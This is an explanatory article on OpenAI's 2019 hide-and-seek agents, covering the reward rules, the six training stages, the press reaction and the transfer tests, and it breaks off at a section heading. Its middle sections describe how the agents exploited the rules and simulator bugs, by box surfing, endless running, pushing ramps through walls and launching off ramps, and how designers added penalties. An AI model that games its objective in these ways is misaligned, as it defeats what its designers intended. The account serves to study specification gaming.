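# OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents and how the public read their physics exploits

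## The hide-and-seek game and how the agents learned to play it

In September 2019 OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, published videos of cartoon figures playing hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The figures were agents, programs that observe a situation and choose actions. Without being taught any tactics, they learned over hundreds of millions of games to build forts, climb into each other's forts with ramps, and eventually ride around on top of boxes, which the researchers had not known was possible. Some agents also exploited flaws in the physics simulator, the software that computes how objects move and collide. People have since read these behaviours as a sign of machine creativity, as funny glitches, or as an early and harmless case of a machine pursuing something other than what its makers intended. Much of the disagreement depends on what the game rewarded and how the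 agents learned.

OpenAI released the work on 17 September 2019 as a blog post with videos, a paper, and the code that generates the arenas. The paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Bowen Baker and six colleagues, appeared in 2020 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

### The arena and the rules

Each game takes place on a flat square floor inside MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. It has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The software generates a new layout of rooms and walls for each game. Agents can move the boxes and ramps but not the rooms or walls.

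An agent can move by applying a force to itself and turning, grab the nearest object so that it travels with the agent, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so the seekers cannot move a box that the hiders have locked.

An agent senses much less than a viewer of the videos sees. It receives the position and speed of an object or another player only if that object or player is within a cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. It also receives distance readings from 30 sensors spaced around its body, much like the laser rangefinders on a robot. Its only information about a box behind a wall is whatever its memory retains from earlier steps. Each teammate chooses its own actions from its own observations.

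One complete game, called an episode, lasts 240 time steps. The first 40% (96 steps) is the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders can run away or move objects around.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher numerical score, called reward. In this game, reward depends almost entirely on whether any seeker can see any hider. While all the hiders are out of sight, each hider gets +1 and each seeker gets −1. If a seeker can see even one hider, every hider gets −1 and every seeker gets +1. Agents get no reward during the preparation phase, and they lose 10 points for leaving the play area, a penalty meant to keep them from running away.

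The +1 or −1 reward comes at every time step, though press coverage left this unclear. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* describes the seekers as losing a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round, which sounds like one reward per game. Baker and colleagues define the quantity that training maximises as a sum of rewards over time steps, and their chart of average reward runs from −50 to 50, a range too wide for a single point per game. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), a follow-up from OpenAI by one of the original researchers and a new co-author, uses the term "per-time step reward" for a slightly modified version of the game.

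In a hypothetical game, a seeker first sees a hider at step 180, and the seekers keep at least one hider in view from then on.

- Steps 1 to 96 are preparation, and both sides get 0.
- Steps 97 to 179 are 83 steps with every hider out of sight, so each hider collects +83 and each seeker −83.
- Steps 180 to 240 are 61 steps with a hider in view, so each hider gets −61 and each seeker +61.

Each hider ends the game on +22 and each seeker on −22. The hiders come out ahead under OpenAI's rule, although being found would have lost them a playground game. They would have broken even if the seekers had spotted them at step 169. Training therefore pushed the hiders to stay out of sight for as long as possible, up to 144 steps, and the seekers to keep a hider in view for as long as possible.

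The rule contains no term for boxes or ramps, and OpenAI stressed in its blog post that the agents had no explicit incentive to touch objects. A hider gains from building a fort only if the fort keeps the seekers from seeing in.

### Training by self-play

A neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, controls each agent. It takes in what the agent senses and its memory, and outputs a probability for each available action. It treats the surrounding objects as an unordered list, so the same network can handle three boxes or nine. Its settings are arbitrary at first, so the agents move around aimlessly.

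During play, a second network, the value function, predicts at every step how much reward is still to come. After each batch of play, the training software adjusts the first network so that actions that led to more reward than predicted become more likely in similar situations, and actions that led to less become less likely. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, keeps each adjustment small so that one odd batch cannot undo what the network has already learned. OpenAI had used the same algorithm and infrastructure for OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, and for Dactyl, its robot hand.

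The agents learned through self-play, in which agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves, so an opponent is rarely far better or worse. In Baker and colleagues' reported runs, all the agents in a game used copies of a single network, each working from its own observations. Agents with separate networks also went through all six stages, but needed more games. A known hazard of self-play is that players drop an old tactic and later fall for it again. In their follow-up, Kanitscheider and Edwards guarded against this by giving each policy a 10% chance of being drawn from an earlier point in training.

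According to Kanitscheider and Edwards, agents first discover new tactics by chance. An agent happens to use an object in a way that gives it an advantage, as when a seeker drags a ramp up against a wall and ends up on the other side. The agent receives a reward, and the actions that led to it become slightly more likely. As the agent repeats them, the training software gets more examples to reinforce. A tactic that needs several actions in the right order may take a very long time to occur by chance.

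### Six stages

Baker and colleagues identified six stages in the agents' play. The counts in the table are theirs, except for the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine. (The magazine puts the fifth stage slightly later than they do, at almost 390 million games.)

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Seekers run after hiders, hiders run away | from early on |
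| 2. Forts | Hiders close themselves in with boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and climb in | about 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps away and lock them | about 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride to the fort on top of a box | about 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can move | about 458 million |

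The sequence of strategies developed because one team's gain is always the other team's loss. A hider lost a point for every step it was in view, so while the agents could only run, hiders benefited from anything that blocked the line of sight, such as a box. The preparation phase gave them 96 undisturbed steps to arrange the boxes. Some hiders learned to push boxes into doorways, and others learned to build a shelter against a wall.

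Once the hiders had a good fort, running faster or searching better no longer helped the seekers, because there was nobody to see. Their reward was close to −1 on each of the 144 steps that counted, so a single accidental trip over the wall by ramp was a huge improvement. The seekers took another 75 million games to make this a habit, and the hiders learned to counter it in only 10 million more. The ramp was now the only thing that made a fort unsafe, and the hiders already knew how to drag and lock objects, so they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before the seekers could move. In some arenas they pulled the ramp into the fort with them.

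*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports the size of these swings in a smaller, 80-step version of the game. The hiders average about 30 points a game once they have forts, about 25 after the seekers learn to use the ramp, and about 40 after the hiders learn to take the ramp away.

The researchers thought ramp defence was the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. None of the first four stages had surprised the team. The fifth, box surfing, emerged after another 270 million games, more than twice as many as the first four had taken together. Had the team stopped training at 200 million games, it would have reported four stages and would not have seen box surfing. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, which they could still climb, then walk up the ramp onto the box and ride it to the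 fort. The movement rules happened to allow this. The delay is easier to understand given how many steps have to go right in a row before the seekers get any reward. The hiders again found a simple answer, locking every box during preparation so that the seekers had nothing to ride.

Researchers call a sequence like this, in which competing agents create ever harder tasks for each other, an autocurriculum. Reward is a poor guide to progress here, because the hiders' average reward rises, falls and rises again while both sides get better. Researchers therefore track how the objects move. Kanitscheider and Edwards, for instance, detect ramp use by a rise in how far the ramp travels during a game, and ramp defence by a rise in how far it travels during the preparation phase, when only hiders can move it.

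### What progress depended on

The first requirement was a large batch size, which is the amount of play the training software gathers before each adjustment of the network. Baker and colleagues counted it in chunks of ten time steps. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks, the agents never learned ramp defence within the number of games the team had allotted. With 32,000 or more, they did, and the number of games they needed changed little as batches grew further, though larger batches mostly saved time. The threshold probably exists because lucky accidents are rare, and a small batch contains too few of them to stand out from the noise.

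With the default settings, the agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to learn ramp defence. Baker told Inverse, an online magazine, that they completed the whole run of nearly 500 million games within five days, or more than a thousand games a second. Mei, Fu and colleagues, who built a training system for experiments of this size, note in *SRL* (2023) that OpenAI never disclosed its computing resources. They tried the existing systems they could obtain, and none could handle the necessary batches of 320,000 time steps.

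Mei and colleagues' own system did reproduce the first four stages, up to five times faster than OpenAI's. This is good evidence that the early stages were not a fluke, though it is not fully independent, since Yi Wu worked on both papers. The result doesn't cover stages five and six, because Mei and colleagues used ramp defence, the fourth stage, as their endpoint. When they doubled the area of the arena but kept the game the same length, the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence with the same computing resources.

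Simulating the game now takes much less computing time than it did in 2019. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (2023), Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues rewrote the game to run entirely on graphics processors and reached 1.9 million steps per second on a single one. At that speed, simulating 458 million games would take about 16 hours, not counting the time for learning.

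The agents' progress also depended on variety in the arenas. In the full version, the number of players, the number of boxes and the walls all change from game to game. When Baker and colleagues removed such variation, fewer stages appeared, and in the most uniform arenas they saw only two of the six. Sometimes a cruder tactic replaced the missing ones, such as a hider carrying a box around as a shield. A random layout will occasionally put a ramp right beside a wall with hiders behind it, where a seeker can easily discover by accident how to use the ramp, but a fixed arena may never offer such a start. The rules also affected how much training the agents needed. Giving each agent a lock of its own, instead of one that the whole team could undo, drastically raised the number of games required.

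OpenAI gave the value function access to the whole arena, including everything out of the agent's sight. The agents did not play with this knowledge, because the value function is used only during training, but it made the function's predictions of future reward much better. For example, a hider in a fort may be about to lose 50 points or none, depending on whether a seeker outside has hold of a ramp, and a value function limited to the hider's view cannot distinguish the two cases. When the researchers limited the value function to each agent's own view and kept the computing budget the same, the agents stalled early in the sequence of strategies.

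Luck also affected what the agents learned. Kanitscheider and Edwards repeated the training at least eight times per condition, with different random starting points, in an arena they had enlarged from 6 to 9 metres to make discoveries harder. With ordinary random layouts, the seekers learned to use ramps in 60% of the runs, and the hiders learned to defend against ramps in only 25%. They then added a second learning system, a "teacher", which chose the starting positions of the boxes and the ramp to favour games the agents could still learn from. With the two best teachers, the hiders learned to defend against ramps in 89% and 100% of the runs.

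## How the agents exploited the simulator

OpenAI ended its blog post with four short clips of what it called surprising behaviours. Seekers ride on top of a box or use a ramp to fly into the air, and hiders run away endlessly with a box or make the ramps disappear from the arena. OpenAI introduced the clips by saying that agents quite often exploit the environment a team builds, or the physics engine, in a way nobody intended. The physics engine is MuJoCo, and the environment is the set of rules OpenAI wrote on top of it, such as what an agent can do and what earns reward. The two box tricks depend on these rules, while the two ramp tricks seem to depend on errors in the physics.

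Ordinary ramp climbing is not one of the four exploits. Agents have no jump action. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues let them push themselves only horizontally, so they gain height only by running into something that turns forward motion into upward motion, such as a ramp. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp. Ramps are therefore the normal way onto a box or over a wall, and seekers climbing them came as no surprise.

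### Box surfing

In one game that Baker and colleagues show in snapshots, a lone hider uses the preparation phase to lock both ramps and shut itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. It leaves another box unlocked. A seeker drags that box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box it is standing on, rides it across the floor to the fort, and jumps in.

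Two of the rules make this possible. Baker and colleagues explain that an agent can apply force to itself whether or not it is on the ground. Grabbing binds an agent to the nearest object within reach, evidently including the box it is standing on. If either rule had been stricter, the seeker could not have moved the box while standing on it.

A person could not travel this way, because someone who stands on a crate and pulls at its edge pushes it backwards with their feet as hard as they pull it forwards with their hands. People walk by pushing against the floor, which pushes back, but the software moves an agent by adding a force directly to its body. When the agent is gripping a box, that force moves both of them, which can happen without any error in MuJoCo.

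A seeker that rides a box into the fort with 50 steps left and keeps a hider in view scores 100 points more than one that never gets in. The box's height also lets the seeker see over walls as it rides.

Box surfing was the only one of the four exploits that became a stage in the agents' development. But Baker and colleagues measured only a slight increase in how far boxes moved once the seekers were free, which suggests that seekers surfed in some games but not most. In Benson's Inverse article, *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Baker says box surfing was probably the team's biggest surprise.

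The hiders responded to surfing by locking the boxes beforehand, but this only partly worked. Their average reward kept falling after they learned to do it. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because one or two hiders often run out of time before locking every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. The designers did not change the movement rule in the experiment they reported, so seekers could still surf whenever the hiders missed a box.

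### Endless running

In rare cases, hiders learn to take a box and run with it forever if nothing penalises them for leaving the play area, according to OpenAI's caption for its clip of endless running. The paper adds that they shield themselves with the box as they run. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reprinted OpenAI's captions.

A hider could stay hidden while moving by keeping the box between itself and the seekers. The outer walls varied from game to game, and when there was a way out, the hider could leave the arena and keep going. The reward rule didn't specify where a hider should be, so a step spent out of sight far beyond the arena earned the same +1 as a step spent inside a fort. Leaving the arena also took the hider away from all the ramps, so seekers could not use one against it.

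OpenAI did not explain why the behaviour was rare. One plausible reason is that a box covers only one direction, which is enough against one seeker chasing the hider but not against two or three who spread out. Experiments in simpler arenas without walls fit this explanation. Hiders there did not progress beyond carrying a box as a shield in one-on-one games, but went on to build forts when teams had up to three players.

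The designers themselves stopped the running, with a 10-point penalty for leaving the play area, an 18-metre square. Baker and colleagues say the penalty applies to agents that go *too far* outside, so there seems to be some margin. They don't say whether it applies once or at every step, but a single penalty would have been a weak deterrent. Being hidden rather than seen is worth two points a step, so a hider that would otherwise have been in view would have made up the 10 points after five steps. The penalty presumably applies at every step spent outside, like the game's other rewards, in which case running away always loses more points than hiding can earn.

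Agents running out of the play area was already a known problem. PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent training games, includes a chase game that penalises the prey for leaving the area so that they "don't run to infinity". The game belongs to a collection first released as the *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* and used in a 2017 paper. Two of that paper's authors, Yi Wu and Igor Mordatch, later worked on hide-and-seek.

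A penalty can also change an unexpected tactic without eliminating it. Baker and colleagues tried a variant in which seekers earn reward by collecting food and hiders lose whatever the seekers gain. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the seekers, who could not yet move on their own, into a corner of the room and wall them in with long boxes. The variant also penalized hiders for standing close to the walls after the preparation phase. When the researchers extended this penalty to the whole game, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. This version of the tactic took about twice as much training to emerge.

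### How simulated objects get inside each other

The two ramp exploits depend on how a physics simulator handles collisions. In the real world, a wall resists a ramp from the moment they touch. A simulator calculates where everything is at one instant, moves time forward by a small fixed amount, and calculates again, so it may not account for what happens in between.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ramp moves at 5 metres per second and the simulator advances in steps of a hundredth of a second. The ramp then moves 5 centimetres per step. If it is 1 centimetre short of a wall at one step, it can be 4 centimetres inside the wall at the next, before the simulator has applied any force to stop it.

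MuJoCo also allows some overlap on purpose. According to the *Computation* chapter of the simulator's current manual, all physical materials give a little when they touch, so its developers use "soft" contacts, in which bodies can sink slightly into each other and the simulated material then pushes them apart. A harder push produces a deeper overlap.

The push has to grow with the overlap, or the objects would stay stuck together. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, which documents another simulator that follows MuJoCo's convention for these settings, gives the acceleration that the correction aims for:

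a = −b·φ̇ − k·φ

Here φ is the amount of overlap and φ̇ is how fast it is changing. k sets how stiff the contact is, and b sets how strongly it damps the motion. Both are set by a time constant T, roughly how long the overlap should take to vanish. For a correction that doesn't overshoot, k is about 1/T². With T at 0.02 seconds, k is 2,500, so an overlap of 1 millimetre calls for an acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, about a quarter of gravity. An overlap of 4 centimetres calls for 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity. A box resting on the floor sits still because it overlaps the floor very little, while an object caught deep inside a wall can shoot out.

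An object that sinks into a thin wall may come out on the wrong side. Collision software commonly separates two overlapping objects along the shortest way out. Once the object is more than halfway through the wall, the shortest way out is the far side, so the force that should have kept it in the arena pushes it out.

MuJoCo is not a crude simulator. When it computes contacts, it accounts for the other forces on an object. Its developers criticise an older approach, which treats contacts as springs and dampers, for ignoring those forces and so introducing an error at every step that it must then correct. But the agents played 458 million games of 240 steps each, or about 110 billion steps, so a glitch that turned up once in a billion steps would have occurred about a hundred times. If the glitch brought reward, training would have made the actions that led to it more likely.

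### Removing the ramps

OpenAI wrote in the caption for the third clip that hiders "abuse contact physics and remove ramps from the play area". According to Benson, the agents pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. The team did not publish a diagnosis of the bug.

The way soft-contact simulators work suggests a probable explanation, though the details may have been different. When a hider grabs a ramp and drives it against a wall, the grip holds the ramp to the hider, the hider's force pushes it forward, and the wall pushes it back. The simulator balances these effects, which can leave the ramp partly inside the wall. The angle would matter because a ramp is a wedge. If its thin edge goes in first, less of it meets the wall, and it may get past the halfway point before the simulator's correction can push it back.

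Removing the ramps from the arena is a better defence for the hiders than locking them, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp. With both ramps out of reach, the seekers could not climb into a fort or onto a box, so the hiders would not need to spend their preparation time locking every box.

OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened, and the paper names no specific remedy for the main version of the game. In a simpler version, with a single room in one corner and fixed interior walls, Baker and colleagues gave agents a negative reward for bringing an object outside the environment, which would discourage the behavior. Hiders in that version could not lock ramps, so they had even more to gain from getting rid of one, but under the rule they pulled the ramp into their room instead.

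### Launching from a ramp

In the last clip, seekers use a ramp to launch themselves into the air. They do this by running at a wall with the ramp at the right angle, according to OpenAI's caption, which Tech Monitor repeated. The researchers published no explanation of the underlying bug here either.

The most likely explanation is again an overlap between bodies. A seeker that runs at a wall while holding a ramp squeezes the ramp between itself and the wall. If the bodies overlap, the simulator forces them apart, and because the ramp's surface slopes, part of that force points upwards. The seeker cannot jump, so any height beyond what its running speed could produce must come from this correction. A simpler possibility is that the seeker ran up a steep ramp at high speed, which would make the launch an extreme version of ordinary climbing. OpenAI listed the behaviour separately, as ramp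 exploitation, which supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

A seeker in the air can see over a wall or land on the other side, and either could earn reward by bringing a hider into view. It is unknown how often seekers managed this. OpenAI did not describe a countermeasure, but the hiders' existing ramp defence should have worked, because a seeker cannot run at a wall with a ramp that the hiders have locked or taken away.

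### Flaws in the rules and errors in the physics

Perfect physics would eliminate only some of the four exploits. Box surfing would still work because the rules would let an agent push itself along in mid-air while holding the box beneath it. Endless running would too, since it needs only an exit and a reward that doesn't depend on location. Ramps would no longer pass through walls, and launching would probably disappear unless it was only a fast climb.

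When OpenAI announced the work, it blurred the difference between breaking the simulator's physics and using it in unforeseen ways. In a tweet that The Sociable reproduced, the company described six strategies, ending with agents using tools "to break our simulated physics". Only box surfing looks like broken physics, and even there the simulator was following its rules. Packt Hub reported that the training environment did not support some of the strategies, but OpenAI had said only that it did not *know* the environment supported them, a statement about what the designers had foreseen. The paper also lists surfing, running and physics errors together as unwanted behaviours.

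A designer can close a gap in the rules by changing a rule, for example by letting an agent push itself only while it touches the floor. Errors in the physics are harder to reduce. Shorter time steps allow less overlap between objects, but halving the step roughly doubles the physics calculations, and the experiment ran for 110 billion game steps. Stiffer contacts correct an overlap faster, but Genesis notes that they also make the equations harder to solve reliably.

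A designer can also leave the error in the simulator and remove the reward for exploiting it. A penalty for taking objects outside the play area does this for vanishing ramps. Launching is harder to discourage this way, because a penalty for rising above the walls would stop it but would also punish seekers that climbed a ramp normally.

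## The case for emergent creativity

The most favourable reading of these behaviours is that the agents invented something. Nobody at OpenAI had thought of riding a box or shown an agent how to do it, but seekers learned to because it worked. People who read the results this way usually care about the process that produced box surfing, not box surfing itself, and they hope the same process in a richer world would turn up things people want.

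### The hope behind the experiment

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues argue that competition in an open-ended physical world "could eventually enable agents to acquire an unbounded number of human-relevant skills". They use "human-relevant" to mean roughly what a person watching would recognise and might want a robot to do, such as building a shelter or using a tool. Their argument is an analogy with evolution, in which one species' advantage gives its neighbours a new problem, and their solutions create further problems that nobody has to design. OpenAI's agents went through six stages of play under a single reward rule. No seventh stage followed in this arena, so "unbounded" is a prediction about larger worlds.

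Bowen Baker, the paper's first author, went further in interviews. In Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that competition between organisms led to humans, and suggested that a scaled-up version of the game might produce agents "complex enough that they could solve real tasks for us". He told Benson that agents in a world more like ours might "solve problems we don't yet have solutions for".

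Danny Lange, vice president of AI at the video game company Unity Technologies, was just as enthusiastic, though he had no part in the project. He told Quanta Magazine that the systems had worked out very quickly how to use tools, and wondered what they would do once they could make their own: "Would they invent a ladder?" The learning was quick only in elapsed time, since the seekers needed about 100 million games, played over about a day, to use a ramp.

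Joel Leibo, a computational neuroscientist at the AI company DeepMind, made the broadest claim. He suggested that the whole history of life may be a kind of self-play that keeps responding to its own earlier innovations. His example was the tiny algae-like creatures that filled the atmosphere with oxygen billions of years ago, which allowed larger, oxygen-breathing animals to evolve. On this view, innovation happens when something upsets a stable arrangement and the old solutions stop working, as forts stopped working once seekers could climb. It doesn't require an innovator with an idea. Leibo was not a detached observer, since he and three DeepMind colleagues had published this theory in March 2019, in the paper that introduced the word *autocurriculum*, and OpenAI thanks him for feedback on the hide-and-seek work.

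Several news outlets described the agents' behavior as creative. Quanta Magazine credited the algorithms with "creative solutions" in its subtitle and called box surfing a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined. It also compared the agents to earlier self-taught game players, including a shogi program that beat people by moving its king to the middle of the board, where human players rarely put it. TechCrunch described an "arms race of ingenuity" in an article that also appeared on the World Economic Forum's site as *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), and VentureBeat wrote of "creative winning strategies". In *Hide_and_seek*, a short note on his website, Baker (2019) listed Vox, New Scientist and MIT Technology Review among the "cool press coverage".

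TechCrunch and Quanta Magazine reported box surfing but not the ramps that vanished through walls or the seekers that flew. Quanta also wrote that the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. This selection favours the creative reading, because box surfing is the exploit that looks most like a skill. Benson did report the vanishing ramps, and drew the hopeful conclusion that an AI that can find and use flaws in a game might also come up with solutions that people would not consider.

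### An older collection of such stories

Researchers had been trading stories like these for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, drawn from 90 that researchers sent in on request. In digital evolution, software copies programs or virtual creatures with random changes, scores the copies, and usually lets the best ones produce the next generation. Jeff Clune, one of the collection's three lead organisers, also gave OpenAI feedback on the hide-and-seek work.

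Some of the anecdotes closely resemble the ramp exploits. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from small cells, to travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures with only a few cells then evolved. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground and the simulator pushed them back out, giving them extra energy that made them vibrate along the ground. The same sequence of overlap and correction probably launched OpenAI's seekers off their ramps. In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to jump, and some evolved to knock two corners of their bodies together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

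Lehman and colleagues call such results creative under what they describe as the standard definition, which requires something both original and effective. The definition does not require thought or intention, and they admit that evolution has no foresight. They also warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look predictable. Box surfing seems obvious once someone has explained that an agent can push itself along in mid-air, but it was not obvious to the people who wrote the rule.

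"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" files the soft robots and the jumping creatures under "unintended debugging", but keeps a separate category for what it calls legitimate solutions. In one of these, a team wanted a six-legged robot to cope with damage. They searched for the fastest way to walk for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot couldn't walk if none of its feet did. The search found a way, which was for the robot to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

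The vanishing ramps belong with the bugs. Box surfing is closer to the elbow walk, because it broke none of the simulator's rules. Strictly speaking, hide-and-seek is not digital evolution, as Baker acknowledged to Quanta Magazine. The training software adjusts one network instead of breeding a population of them. But both methods try variations without understanding them and keep whatever scores well, so the collection's argument also applies to OpenAI's agents. Lehman and colleagues also connect their stories to AI safety research on badly chosen rewards, which makes the collection equally useful to people who draw a more worrying lesson from it.

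### Evidence that the agents discovered something

The best argument that the agents invented their tool use is that they earned no reward for using objects. An agent rewarded for using a tool has not discovered what the tool is for. Most earlier research on tool use had made using the tool the goal, according to Quanta Magazine.

The designers still deserve a good part of the credit. They put climbable ramps in the arena, gave the agents actions for grabbing and locking objects, and expected them to build forts. The food-collecting variant may be a better example of invention. In it, the hiders walled in the seekers instead of the food, a tactic that nobody had planned for and that didn't depend on an error in the physics.

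The way hiders divided the work is further evidence. TechCrunch noted that there was often too little time for both hiders to chase ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other dealt with the ramps. VentureBeat describes hiders each bringing their own box to the site of a shelter. No one had assigned these roles. The hiders shared one network, so a builder and a ramp-fetcher differed only in where they stood and what they had seen. The team reward gave them a reason to cooperate.

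Larger teams locked more boxes, but this is weaker evidence of teamwork than it may seem, because more hiders would lock more boxes even if each ignored the others. Three hiders locked 36% more boxes than one. With plenty of boxes and a perfect division of the work, they would have locked three times as many, but boxes were limited and the hiders needed some for the fort, so the possible maximum was lower. The different roles that TechCrunch describes are more convincing evidence, although they come from watching games rather than from a count.

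OpenAI's most direct evidence is a comparison with agents driven by curiosity alone. In this approach, called intrinsic motivation, an agent gets a reward for reaching situations that are new to it, whether or not they are useful. OpenAI used a version that counts how often an agent has been in each situation and gives larger rewards for rarer ones, so the agent always has an incentive to explore. A common formula for such a bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, which gives a reward of 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth.

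The result depends on what counts as a new situation. In OpenAI's first version, only the positions of the boxes on the floor counted, so agents could earn reward only by moving boxes to new places. This gave them a much more direct reason to handle boxes than any hider had, yet they moved the boxes around in what OpenAI calls a "seemingly undirected fashion", while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. In another version, everything the agents could observe counted, and they did even less of interest with the objects. This is probably because almost every moment is new when so many details count, so an agent can collect its bonus just by wandering.

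This comparison rules out the idea that agents will build forts if they just push boxes around for long enough. It is less clear that competition produces better skills, because OpenAI judged the behaviours by how easily a person could interpret them. People know hide-and-seek, so they can see what a fort is for. An agent that seeks novelty would look aimless to them even if it did its job perfectly. OpenAI recognised that judging by eye would get harder as the environments grew, and proposed tests to measure what the agents had learned.

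### Objections from other researchers

Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, doubted that the work was useful. AI systems had already invented strategies that beat experts at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and he told Quanta Magazine, "I see no groundbreaking methods here." Baker and colleagues hardly disagree about the methods, since they credit standard reinforcement learning at scale in their abstract.

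Igor Mordatch, one of the paper's authors, replied that the hide-and-seek agents differed in what they were free to do. He found it hard to imagine a Dota or Go agent "jumping out of the game" to solve real tasks, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had taught themselves to make their own tools. "Make" overstates what happened, since the agents arranged boxes and ramps that the designers had supplied. But Mordatch is right that moving objects to block a view is closer to ordinary physical work than anything in Go. He offered no evidence in his reply on whether the agents could use their skills outside the game.

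Other critics pointed to how much practice the agents needed. TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019) calls the work very impressive but no breakthrough. It advises against describing the behaviour as intelligent, because the agents needed millions of attempts to learn things a person grasps without thinking, such as that a box in a doorway keeps people out. A person playing one game a minute without sleeping would need about 48 years to play the 25 million games the agents needed to learn to build forts, and more than 700 years to reach box surfing.

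That comparison is a little unfair to the agents, which started with no knowledge of objects, while a person has handled them since childhood. Baker and colleagues concede that their agents need an "enormous amount of experience", and think this is probably because the reward is not directly tied to the behaviours that emerge. If so, the indirect reward explains the slow learning and is also the best argument for creativity. Agents rewarded for touching ramps would probably have learned to climb much sooner, but nobody would have called that a discovery.

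Simulated practice is also cheap. Synced reports that training up to the final stage took three to four days on 16 graphics processors and 4,000 ordinary ones. At a few cents per processor-hour, renting the ordinary processors would have cost about $20,000. TechTalks suggests that similar projects can easily cost tens of millions, which may be true of a whole research programme but not of a single run this size. A physical robot can't practise this way. *Ready or Not*, an article from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, praises the agents' clever solutions and imagines rescue robots using similar strategies, but points out that a method needing 480 million rounds can only be used in simulation.

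Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked what such projects are trying to imitate. Evolution can fit a creature to one niche, as with a spider that builds excellent webs. Humans and other higher animals can also solve problems on the spot, even unfamiliar ones, as when a person props a door open with a chair. The hide-and-seek agents cope with some novelty, because the arena changes from game to game. But the objects, rules and aim stay the same, so playing well doesn't show which kind of ability the agents have.

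The researchers were cautious about this too. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents are "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". Mordatch said their behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it was unclear whether they organised their knowledge as humans do.

### The five transfer tests

OpenAI's transfer tests, which measure how far training on one task helps with another, come closest to answering Toussaint. Baker and colleagues, whose results are given below, took a network that had learned hide-and-seek, reset its last layer and trained it further on each of five new tasks. They compared it with a network that had first trained on curiosity and with one that started from scratch. The tasks used the same kinds of objects, senses and actions as the game, which should have made transfer fairly easy.

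| Test | What the agent has to do | How hide-and-seek training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall and keep track of how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
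| Construction From Blueprint | Place boxes on up to four target sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower to reach it |

In the Object Counting test, unlike the others, the researchers left the trained network unchanged and trained only a small add-on to read the answer from its memory. The test shows whether the network already kept track of objects it could no longer see, which should help in a game about hiding.

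Shelter Construction is the most revealing result. The hiders had built shelters around themselves in hundreds of millions of games, but this gave them no advantage over a network with no experience of boxes when the task was to build one around a cylinder. OpenAI says the agents can move objects precisely enough to build shelters in the game, but a small amount of further training isn't enough for them to use this skill in other contexts.

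OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills are "entangled". An agent learns to move boxes in the situations that occur in hide-and-seek, not as a general skill, and further training can't easily separate the movement from the situation. According to VentureBeat, the researchers suspect that the agents did better on three tests because they reused ways of representing what they sensed, such as where the rooms and boxes are, while the other two tests would have required them to reuse skills.

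Baker and colleagues also gave the tests to agents saved at different stages of training. On the two construction tasks, agents that had only learned to chase and run away did about as well as agents that had gone on to build forts and use ramps. The tool use that made the experiment famous therefore can't explain much of the small advantage in Construction From Blueprint.

These results don't rule out competition producing general skills. OpenAI expected agents to learn more general skills in more varied worlds, where they would have to use each skill in many contexts. That is plausible, since the agents needed varied arenas to reach all six stages. But it was a prediction about future experiments, and press accounts didn't always separate it from the findings. Synced and VentureBeat reported the mixed test scores. TechCrunch didn't mention the tests and suggested that competition may be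 a far better way to develop "useful and robust skills" than letting agents explore on their own.

### What "creative" can mean here

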